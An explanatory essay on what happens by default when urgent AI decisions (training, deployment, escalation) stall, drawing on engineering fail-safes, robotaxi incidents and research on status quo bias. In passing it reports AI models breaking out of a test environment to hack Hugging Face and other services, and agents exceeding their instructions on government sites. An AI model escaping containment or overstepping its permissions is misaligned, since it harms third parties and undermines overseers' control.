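# Default outcomes when an urgent AI decision stalls

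## What is a default outcome, and when has a decision stalled?

A default outcome is what happens if the people responsible for a decision have taken no valid decision by the deadline. Every decision with a deadline has one, whether or not anybody planned it. Default outcomes now matter in practice for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models. These companies must choose whether to go on training a model that behaved dangerously in a test, withdraw one that customers already use, or warn a government, and waiting has consequences in each case. People still make these choices. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how far AI now does the company's research, OpenAI states that humans decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. A decision can stall when the people making it disagree, turn up late or lack the facts.

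Suppose a six-member company board must decide by Friday at 17:00 whether to continue a training run. It splits three to three, and nobody has a casting vote. After the deadline, the run either continues, making the model a little more capable by Saturday morning, or stops. Either way, three members get the outcome they wanted, even though the board didn't choose it.

When members split three to three, the same opinions can produce different outcomes depending on how the company framed the question. Suppose a motion needs a majority, so a tie defeats it. If the motion is "stop the run", it fails and the run continues. If permission to train expires on Friday and the motion is "extend the permission", it fails and the run stops. Under a stop by default, an activity ends, or may not begin, unless someone approves it; under a proceed by default, it continues, or may begin, unless someone stops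 it.

A decision has stalled when it is due and nobody has made it, whether because of disagreement, delay, absence or missing evidence. A deadlock is a stall caused by disagreement among people whose consent the rules require. The six-member board is in deadlock. If two members had been on a flight, leaving too few for a valid vote, the decision would have stalled without a deadlock. The same is true if all of a board's members refuse to vote until a late safety test comes in. A casting vote would end the six-member board's deadlock, but it wouldn't help a board that is waiting for test results.

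If the board votes four to two to postpone until Monday, it has not stalled, because it has made a valid decision to move its own deadline (although a board that does this every week is hard to tell from one that has stalled). Weak evidence alone is not a stall either, because people can still make a decision while the facts are unsettled. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, a model in development, and the results left open whether Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded within days that it could not rule this out, and it announced that conclusion the next day.

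A decision also needs a deadline before it can count as stalled. The deadline can be a set time or an event, such as the end of one stage of training. Without one, the decision is never late, and whatever is already happening continues.

### Where a default comes from

Some defaults come from a written rule, such as the one in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software monitors models during training and testing, and if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A team that is split over the alarm hasn't met that standard, so under this rule a deadlock ends in a pause. However, OpenAI describes no automatic cut-off, so the activity would presumably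 continue if nobody answered the page.

Technical design is another source of default outcomes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, examines months of training on a cluster of 504 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Software restarts a crashed run without human approval, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts. Lablup's engineers built this for hardware faults, and a third of the 12 chains of automatic retries got the run going again, against 12.5% for manual recovery. The software also makes proceeding the default. If the board's run crashed at 17:00 on Friday, software of this kind would try to restart it at about 17:11, whether or not the board had finished voting. Designers can build other responses to a fault, either fail-safe (the system drops into a harmless state) or fail-operational (it keeps working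 because a halt would be dangerous).

The remaining source is inertia, where nobody chose the outcome. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the GPUs allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that researchers moved their experiments to unrestricted models, and colleagues' anecdotes support that reading. This is only one week at one company, but it illustrates how a total can stay level without anybody deciding that it should, as people find uses for freed chips. Inertia is harder to spot than a rule or software because there is no text or code to inspect.

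The sources can conflict. A charter may require the run to stop at 17:00 while the cluster's software is set to keep it running and the night shift is used to leaving it alone. In that case, the run continues until somebody enforces the charter.

### Training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they train the model on enormous amounts of text, images or other data, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Later stages refine the model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones as the model attempts tasks.

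While a training run continues, the chips keep adjusting the model's weights. Stopping the run ends the processes on those chips and loses only the work done since the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from which the run can resume. In the main phase of the training that Lablup studied, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and loading one after a stop took a median of 31 minutes. Operators who ended a run shortly after a save lost three to six minutes of training, whereas unexpected failures late in the interval erased two to three hours.

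Interruptions cost more on larger runs. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster ways of saving checkpoints, considers Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on some 16,000 GPUs. With a save every 30 minutes, an average failure meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work, or about 15 minutes on every chip. A weekend pause would waste far more. If the board's run were this size and stopped from Friday at 17:00 until Monday at 9:00, the chips would sit idle for 64 hours, wasting roughly a million GPU-hours. At the cloud prices behind *Checkmate*'s estimates, that time would cost about $9 million. The cost would be lower if the company gave the chips other work in the meantime, as OpenAI's researchers seem to have done.

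Reinforcement learning is a little harder to interrupt cleanly. Some machines generate the model's attempts while others, called learners, use those attempts to update the weights, and the two groups can be at different points when the run halts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that restoring a failed learner requires both its training state and its place in the data. The run can resume if both were saved.

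The more serious difference is that the model may act on the world while it trains. Reinforcement-learning runs can give a model tools, the ability to execute code and access to networks. If a run that should have stopped on Friday continues into Saturday, the developer can delete the weights or return to an earlier checkpoint, but it can't undo what the model did in the meantime, including any harm to others. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment that July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

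### Deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish internal deployment, for the developer's own work, from external deployment to customers or the public. Most outside users reach a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can stop the deployment by switching off access and can restore it later. Customers who rely on the service lose it in the meantime. Switching off access doesn't undo the answers the model has already given or what people did with them.

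Using a model internally also has effects that remain after the model is withdrawn. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Withdrawing Claude on a Friday evening would slow the engineers at once but leave all of that code in place. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a company could put one named person in charge of responding to signs of misbehaviour, with the power to take internal models out of use. This would prevent deadlock, but the decision could still stall if that person were asleep.

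Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't shut the model off, because users run it on their own machines. OpenAI once postponed such a release to allow for more safety tests, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explains that the timing mattered because nobody can retract weights after release. If the decision stalls before release, the company loses time and perhaps market share, but it can still publish later.

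### Escalation

Escalation can mean warning others about a danger, or threatening or using force to stop it. Warnings have become fairly common. OpenAI told the US administration that it planned to delay Astra's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also alerted federal agencies after its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Anthropic's chief executive welcomes (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

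A warning is only a message, but the sender cannot unsend it. They can correct it later, though a false alarm may damage trust or start a panic. Silence is easy to reverse until the harm arrives, when a warning becomes worthless.

The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international agreement to slow AI. Each side would stand to lose its computing hardware, because unused chips could drive a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. The words "stop" and "proceed" need care when a decision involves this kind of force. Suppose a government has threatened to disable a rival's data centre on Friday at 17:00 unless the rival halts a training run, and its own ministers then split evenly. Depending on the standing orders, the threat lapses or the attack goes ahead. If the threat lapses, the government can still attack on Monday, though with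 less credibility and against a model that has had three more days of training. An attack on Friday destroys equipment, may kill people and invites retaliation, and the ministers cannot reverse it on Monday.

### The hold

A hold is a default between stopping everything and proceeding with everything. Systems already running keep running, but nothing new is trained, released or given more access. It appeals to people who think a full stop would give up too much but don't want AI to advance just because a decision has stalled. Amodei, for example, calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing it down.

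Real arrangements come close to this in different ways. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while smaller runs and tests went ahead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The AI Futures Project outlines a stricter arrangement, in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve existing models to outside customers. The public would keep its chatbots, but no frontier training would take place.

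The difference matters to the six-member board because the disputed run is already under way. Under the plain meaning of a hold, the run may finish its current stage, but it gets no extra chips, no further stage and no release. Under the stricter version, the operators save a checkpoint on Friday and stop the run, while the company's older models stay in service. A company that adopts a hold therefore has to write down beforehand whether a run in progress may finish its current stage, or the board will split over that too.

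### Why deadlines may become short

This matters more because a board can't always take another month. AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, which may shorten the time available. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven. Length means how long the task would take a human, and the usual measure counts tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. If a board met every three months, models could handle tasks about 35% longer at each meeting at the older rate, and about 68% longer at the newer one. Task length doesn't directly measure danger, but a safety assessment from the previous meeting describes a weaker model than the one now under discussion.

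Forecasts of what comes next are far less certain. Purely as an example, the AI Futures Project uses a gap of 1.5 years between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The same board would meet six times in that period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's judgement, and he offers no model to support it.

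There are reasons to expect less of a rush. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, yet the company does not expect overall progress to speed up in proportion, because the steps that are hard to automate come to limit the pace. At Anthropic, human reviewers already cannot keep up with the amount of code Claude writes. Board approval is another such step, and if work has to wait for it, the company gains time to think. But when the default is to proceed, work continues without a decision, and faster research means that more happens before the next vote.

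## What do engineers mean by a safe default?

To engineers, a safe default is the response that does the least harm given what a machine is doing when a fault occurs. That may mean stopping, handing the task to a person or finishing the job, so engineers don't treat stopping as safe in itself. They have designed automatic stops since the nineteenth century, mostly for cases where part of a machine fails and nobody has time to decide what it should do. This is a narrower problem than a stalled AI decision, for which an automatic stop is the obvious remedy if work would otherwise continue.

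### Three responses to a fault

A fail-safe system moves into a harmless state by itself when something fails. The classic example is the automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse introduced on American railways in 1872. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has a valve and its own reservoir of air. The valve keeps the brakes off while the pressure in the pipe stays up. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into a cylinder that applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, but air also escapes if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, and the carriages then brake without anybody acting. In Westinghouse's earlier design, pressure in the pipe applied the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without any. Dead-man switches apply the same principle to people by acting when an expected signal from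 a person fails to arrive.

An aircraft about to land in fog cannot stop if its automatic landing system develops a fault, but the system can be fail-passive. According to the definitions in *Fail-passive Automatic Landing System*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, a fault in such a system causes no significant change in the aircraft's trim, path or attitude, but the system doesn't complete the landing, and the pilot takes over. One typical arrangement has two autopilots and a device that compares them. If they disagree, the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the device disconnects both and leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is still flying steadily.

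A fail-operational landing system can finish the approach and landing with whatever parts still work after a failure. This takes more equipment, such as a third autopilot, so that the system can follow the two that agree if one differs. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's rules for landing in very poor visibility, requires a system that has lost its spare capacity in a first failure to behave as a fail-passive one from then on. If a second fault occurs, the pilot must take over the landing.

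Even a fail-operational system doesn't always continue after a failure, and the safe response can reverse within seconds. The FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines an "alert height" above the runway, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If one of the duplicate parts fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach and climbs away. If it fails below that height, the system completes the landing, because at 100 feet an airliner is roughly ten seconds from touching down, and a sudden change of plan in fog is riskier than landing with one fewer autopilot.

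### A stopped reactor still makes heat

A nuclear reactor needs both kinds of design. To shut it down, operators or automatic systems insert control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction within seconds. In many designs the rods go in by themselves if power fails, so this part is fail-safe. However, the chain reaction leaves radioactive material in the fuel, which keeps giving off heat as it decays, even with the rods in. This decay heat is about 6 to 7% of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and still around 0.5% a day later.

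Even these small shares amount to a lot of heat. Two of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after shutdown, each would still give off about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 15 tonnes of water an hour. Somebody or something has to keep replacing that water, so the cooling has to be fail-operational.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running. All three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and emergency diesel generators started powering the cooling. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Over the next few days the fuel in all three reactors melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000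 people left their homes.

In Unit 1, closing the valves on a backup cooling system that could run without pumps was safe if a pipe broke but dangerous if the core was overheating. The designers made the valves close at any sign of a broken pipe, to keep radioactive steam from escaping, and they treated a loss of control power as such a sign. When the flood cut that power, the valves probably closed, shutting off cooling that the reactor badly needed.

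### When the car chose the wrong stop

Designers of self-driving cars call their safe stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates how safe the stop is. The industry standard requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

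Both of the car's possible responses to a collision were meant to be safe. The software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where and how hard (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). According to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the pedestrian was so low and so close that the laser sensors could hardly detect her, and the software recorded an impact on the car's side. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it was designed to move to the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, a map error led the software to look for another stopping place.

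Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks the road. He also suspects, without direct evidence, that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic led the designers to favour moving. Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

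### When every car asked for help at once

Staying still was the cautious choice in October 2023, but two years later, cars that stayed still obstructed an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Google's sister company Waymo (2026) reported in a filing that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

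This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. That figure overstates the problem because it counts stops rather than cars, and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

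The city's account shows the harm that the remaining delays could do. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency and the emergency services describe an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Another Waymo held up a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout, but it also thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

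A cautious rule can break down abruptly because a queue keeps growing once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. At 12 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If demand doubles to 24 a minute, only a fifth more than the workers can handle, the queue grows by four cars every minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes, and the delay is still rising.

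Several things can make such a queue worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have added delays. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo told a later city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to hotline calls from first responders trying to clear the jam.

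A fail-passive landing system also relies on a human, but every aircraft that uses one has a pilot on board. Waymo's cars shared a pool of remote workers, which is efficient when the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once. Waymo had set its confirmation rules during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and those rules had worked during smaller power cuts. In this blackout, each car did what its designers intended, but the fleet clogged the streets. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

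The same weakness can affect any rule that requires a system to pause and ask. Designers need to know how many requests one event could trigger at once, and what happens to those that nobody answers. OpenAI's rule of pausing an activity unless its teams can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes would have this problem if a single fault set off dozens of alarms.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. Part of the fix for too much caution was therefore to let the cars proceed. Large events remained a problem. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, the city's mayor wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

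### A halt that people raced to beat

Investors knew that a stop was coming when China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far, on its stock exchanges on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading paused for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day. The pause was supposed to give people time to calm down.

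On the first day the index fell 5% soon after lunch, and trading paused. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the same thing happened before 10 am, after only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

A shareholder who expects the market to shut after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5 or 6%, before trading stops. Those sales push prices closer to the limit, which gives other shareholders a stronger reason to sell. The Chinese regulator blamed this "magnet effect", though it was probably not the whole cause. The currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices might have dropped anyway.

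The spacing of the limits seems to have mattered as well. After the 15-minute pause, Chinese investors were only two percentage points away from a full closure. American exchanges pause at 7% and again at 13%, and close only at 20%. In March 2020 they paused four times at 7%, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. The two markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people rush less when the final halt is further off.

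### Four tests for a proposed stop

A stopped state is stable if it stays harmless without power, staff or further decisions for as long as the stop may last. In July 2013 a crew member parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with the locomotives' air brakes and some hand brakes on. Firefighters then shut down the engine to put out a fire, which left no compressor running, and air leaked out of the locomotives' brakes. The hand brakes alone couldn't hold the train. After standing still for about two hours, the last of them with the engine off, it rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Anyone who proposes a stop should say how long it will hold and what it needs in the meantime.

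Whether stopping an activity is safe depends partly on who or what relies on it, beyond the obvious customers. The ambulance crew in San Francisco hadn't ordered a Waymo, but they needed it to move. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars off the road during big events would avoid that problem but create another, because an emergency-room technician may need a ride to the hospital. When other people rely on an activity, stopping it safely requires either putting a substitute in place first or stopping in stages.

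The easier a system is to restart, the more readily people should stop it. Waymo resumed most of its service the day after the blackout. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than four or five hours, the metal in its cells may solidify, and a full restart can take months. If a stop would prevent a $100 million harm and costs $1 million, it is worth making whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. If restarting raises the cost to $50 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. An easy restart therefore lets people stop on weak evidence, which is often all they have when a decision is urgent.

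Expecting a stop can change how people behave. Chinese investors sold early because they could see exactly where the limit was. People may also avoid triggering a stop they dislike. An engineer who knows that reporting a fault will halt a project for a month has a reason to call it a minor glitch, though a shorter stop would weaken that temptation. Hiding the exact trigger can make it harder for people to act before the stop takes effect, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the stop will work.

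## Why does a group that cannot decide usually carry on as before?

A group that cannot decide usually carries on as before because carrying on needs no decision, whereas changing course needs somebody to act and enough others to agree. This would happen even if every member weighed the options fairly, but experiments suggest that many people tend to favour whatever already exists and avoid acting, so fewer of them press for a change. The strength of this bias varies a great deal between situations, and its direction can change too. People tend to favour continuing an AI training run once it is under way, but waiting if it hasn't started.

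Status quo bias is a preference for the current situation, or for an earlier choice, beyond what its merits justify. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. A default effect is the extra popularity an option gains when people get it unless they choose something else. Either bias can produce a default effect, and so can lack of effort.

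Status quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. If a magazine subscription renews automatically, both biases favour keeping it. If it lapses unless the reader renews, status quo bias still favours keeping it, but omission bias favours letting it go. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) tested cases like the second and found that people preferred inaction even when it brought change. Their later experiments also found some attachment to the status quo itself, so both biases seem to exist.

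### Sticking with the current choice

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some saw the options presented neutrally, while others saw one of the same options described as the current arrangement. In one question, a road-safety commission had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer highways. The share of students who chose to give 70% to cars was 18% when the commission had no existing split, and 52% when it was already dividing its budget that way.

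Across all the questions, an option's share as the status quo was roughly 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share when no option was the status quo. If two options would otherwise split people evenly, the one already in place would win by about 59 to 41. The bias helps unpopular options most. Being the status quo would raise an option's share from 10% to about 25%, but from 80% only to 83%.

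People also stuck with earlier choices after the conditions that had justified them changed. Students running an imaginary airline chose how many aircraft to lease for each of two years, and could change the number at no cost. In the clearest of four versions, 79% of students who had first planned for a good year kept a large fleet for the bad year that followed, compared with 62% who leased a large fleet when their first forecast was for a bad year. Two of the versions showed no statistically significant effect.

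The students had no money at stake, and the groups were small. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 people each. The bias appeared in three of the four and was strongest for the safety commission's budget. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered, perhaps because changing a colour costs almost nothing and the result is predictable.

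### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

In their best-known experiment on omission bias, published in 1990, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children (recounted in Baron and Ritov, 1994, *Reference points and omission bias*). A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

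Flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, so somebody who cared only about their child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer. Most people set their limit well below 9, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Somebody with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, even though refusing it would leave their child more likely to die. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. People were much less reluctant when the researchers said the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu, which suggests that people object partly to creating new victims.

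Regret may be part of the explanation. In another of their experiments, 62 students compared two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels and missed a chance to make 10,000, one by keeping his shares and the other by switching. About 68% thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. When both investors had instead got the better result, a smaller majority thought the one who had switched would feel better. Action seems to intensify both regret and satisfaction.

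Somebody who halts a dangerous AI project may regret it without ever knowing whether it helped. They can see the idle chips, the missed launch and the annoyed colleagues, but if the halt prevented a disaster, nobody sees the disaster. In the investor experiment, by contrast, the students knew what each investor had missed. Fear of blame also discourages action. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias were more reluctant to vaccinate because they expected to be more to blame for side effects.

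Not everyone accepts that omission bias is general. Connolly and Reb (2003) found that fear of regret led some people to favour vaccination and others to oppose it, and that few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice. They saw no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important part in vaccination decisions. Other researchers have suggested that people sometimes prefer acting, or that an apparent preference for inaction is really a preference for whatever is normal. At an AI company where training runs almost always finish, stopping one is both an action and a departure from the norm, so it would be hard to tell which of the two puts people off.

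*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was moderate, at 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. It was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions, so the vaccine experiment may overstate how much it affects people's choices. Checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones, were mixed, though the effect remained after most of the corrections.

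### How strong are defaults?

There is more evidence on defaults, but it is more disputed. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Where people had a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no significant effect in ten and the reverse effect in two. The team's checks suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing.

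A wider dispute followed over "nudges", such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. A large review had found that nudges had a small to medium effect on average, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that no evidence of an effect remained after a proper correction. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, arguing that an average is not very informative when the results differ so much.

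Trials by government teams suggest that nudges have a small but real effect. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in journal studies but by only 1.4 points in 126 government trials covering 23 million people. The trials tested nudges in general, so they don't show how strong defaults are. For defaults alone, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations, close to the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues had found. That average rests on only 14 results, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably influence people, but this evidence doesn't justify expecting a 27-point shift in a boardroom.

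Haste may strengthen the effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults favouring a desired behaviour had a bigger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or disappeared. An urgent AI decision leaves little time, although directors with a day to think have far more than someone filling in an online form.

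### When carrying on makes sense

Keeping a default can be sensible when switching takes a lot of time or money, or when the alternatives are uncertain. Analysis also takes effort, so people who have thought a choice through may reasonably keep it until something important changes. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that long-serving Harvard employees were roughly two to four times as likely as new employees of similar age to have the university's oldest type of health plan. They saw this as strong evidence of bias. But the plan let members choose their own doctor, and someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years loses more by leaving than a newcomer does by not joining.

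People can also take a default as a recommendation, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they did. A director who doesn't understand a training run might reason that the engineers who approved it did. That is a fair inference if the engineers knew what the board now knows, but they did not if the board is meeting because of something alarming the model did after they approved the run. And if the run continues only through inertia, nobody recommended continuing it.

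Switching costs and advice don't seem to explain everything. The original questionnaire ruled out switching costs, either explicitly or through the situation it described, and the bias still appeared. Participants may have imagined costs anyway, which would fit the weak result for car colours. The cost of stopping a real training run is partly measurable, so the group can ask a director who wants to continue how much a stop would cost and whether avoiding the danger is worth that much.

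### From one person to a board

The experiments above tested people individually, so their results don't apply directly to boards. Voting rules alone can favour the status quo. Suppose each member of the six-member board is equally likely to want the run to continue or stop, and decides independently. A motion to stop needs four votes, so the run continues about 66% of the time, even though no member is biased. If each member instead has a 59% chance of wanting the run to continue, matching the split found in the student experiments, it continues about 81% of the time.

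The result changes if permission to train expires and the board must vote to extend it. The run then continues about 34% of the time with unbiased members and about 52% of the time with members who have the same bias. The bias adds 15 to 18 percentage points, while the choice of motion changes the result by about 30. These figures are only illustrative because real directors influence one another. Still, they suggest that a company can do more by changing what happens after a tied vote than by trying to remove its directors' bias.

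Training directors to notice the bias might not help much. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students accepted the overall pattern when they heard about it but doubted that they would show the bias themselves. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, adds that telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to change how much it affects them. The effect does depend on whether they already wanted the option.

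Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite two suggestive cases from real organisations. The inquiry into the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never halted a dam once construction had begun, even when safety flaws came to light. The aircraft maker Lockheed kept building the unprofitable L-1011 airliner in the hope of recovering its investment, and its shares rose 18% the day after it announced that it was cancelling the plane.

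These cases can't show that status quo bias made the organisations carry on. A manager who reverses a decision may look as if they got it wrong the first time, so even one who sees the facts clearly has a reason to continue. Money already spent, future revenue and the hope of gaining from delay can also lead managers to continue.

People seem more willing to make a small change than a large one. When Harvard introduced a cheaper version of its oldest plan, 8.1% of employees changed plans that year, compared with less than 4% in each of the next two years. Most of them switched from the old plan to its cheaper version. A board that won't stop a run might still agree to withhold extra chips or pause for a day.

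### A run under way and a run not yet started

Baron and Ritov point out that many people would not end life-sustaining treatment for a patient, yet would not start the same treatment for an identical patient. AI training has the same structure. Suppose a test suggests a one-in-fifty chance that a model will cause serious harm. Directors who start training despite that result would feel responsible for the harm. A month into the run, stopping is the act, and continuing feels like merely letting things happen. This is an inference from experiments about medicine and money, not a finding about AI developers, but the difference between starting and stopping is just as clear in a training run.

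The reluctant participants in the vaccine experiment in effect counted a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from flu. In the earlier example, spending $1 million on a stop to prevent a $100 million harm is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%. Directors who gave the same extra weight to losses caused by stopping would wait until the chance exceeded 2%. If restarting raised the cost of the stop to $50 million, they would never stop, because they would count that cost as $100 million, which even certain harm would only equal.

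How the company sets the default determines whether the two biases work together:

| Situation | Doing nothing means | Keeping things as they are means | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run continues unless somebody stops it | Continuing | Continuing | Towards continuing |
| A run stops unless somebody renews permission | Stopping | Continuing | Mixed |
| A new run needs approval | Waiting | Waiting | Towards waiting |
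| A new run starts at a set time unless somebody objects | Starting | Waiting | Mixed |

An expiring permission changes the result of a tie, and it also makes continuing something that directors must actively do and may feel responsible for. Ritov and Baron's 1992 results suggest that this would make some of them more willing to let the run end. The effect might fade if renewal became routine, because signing the form would then be normal.

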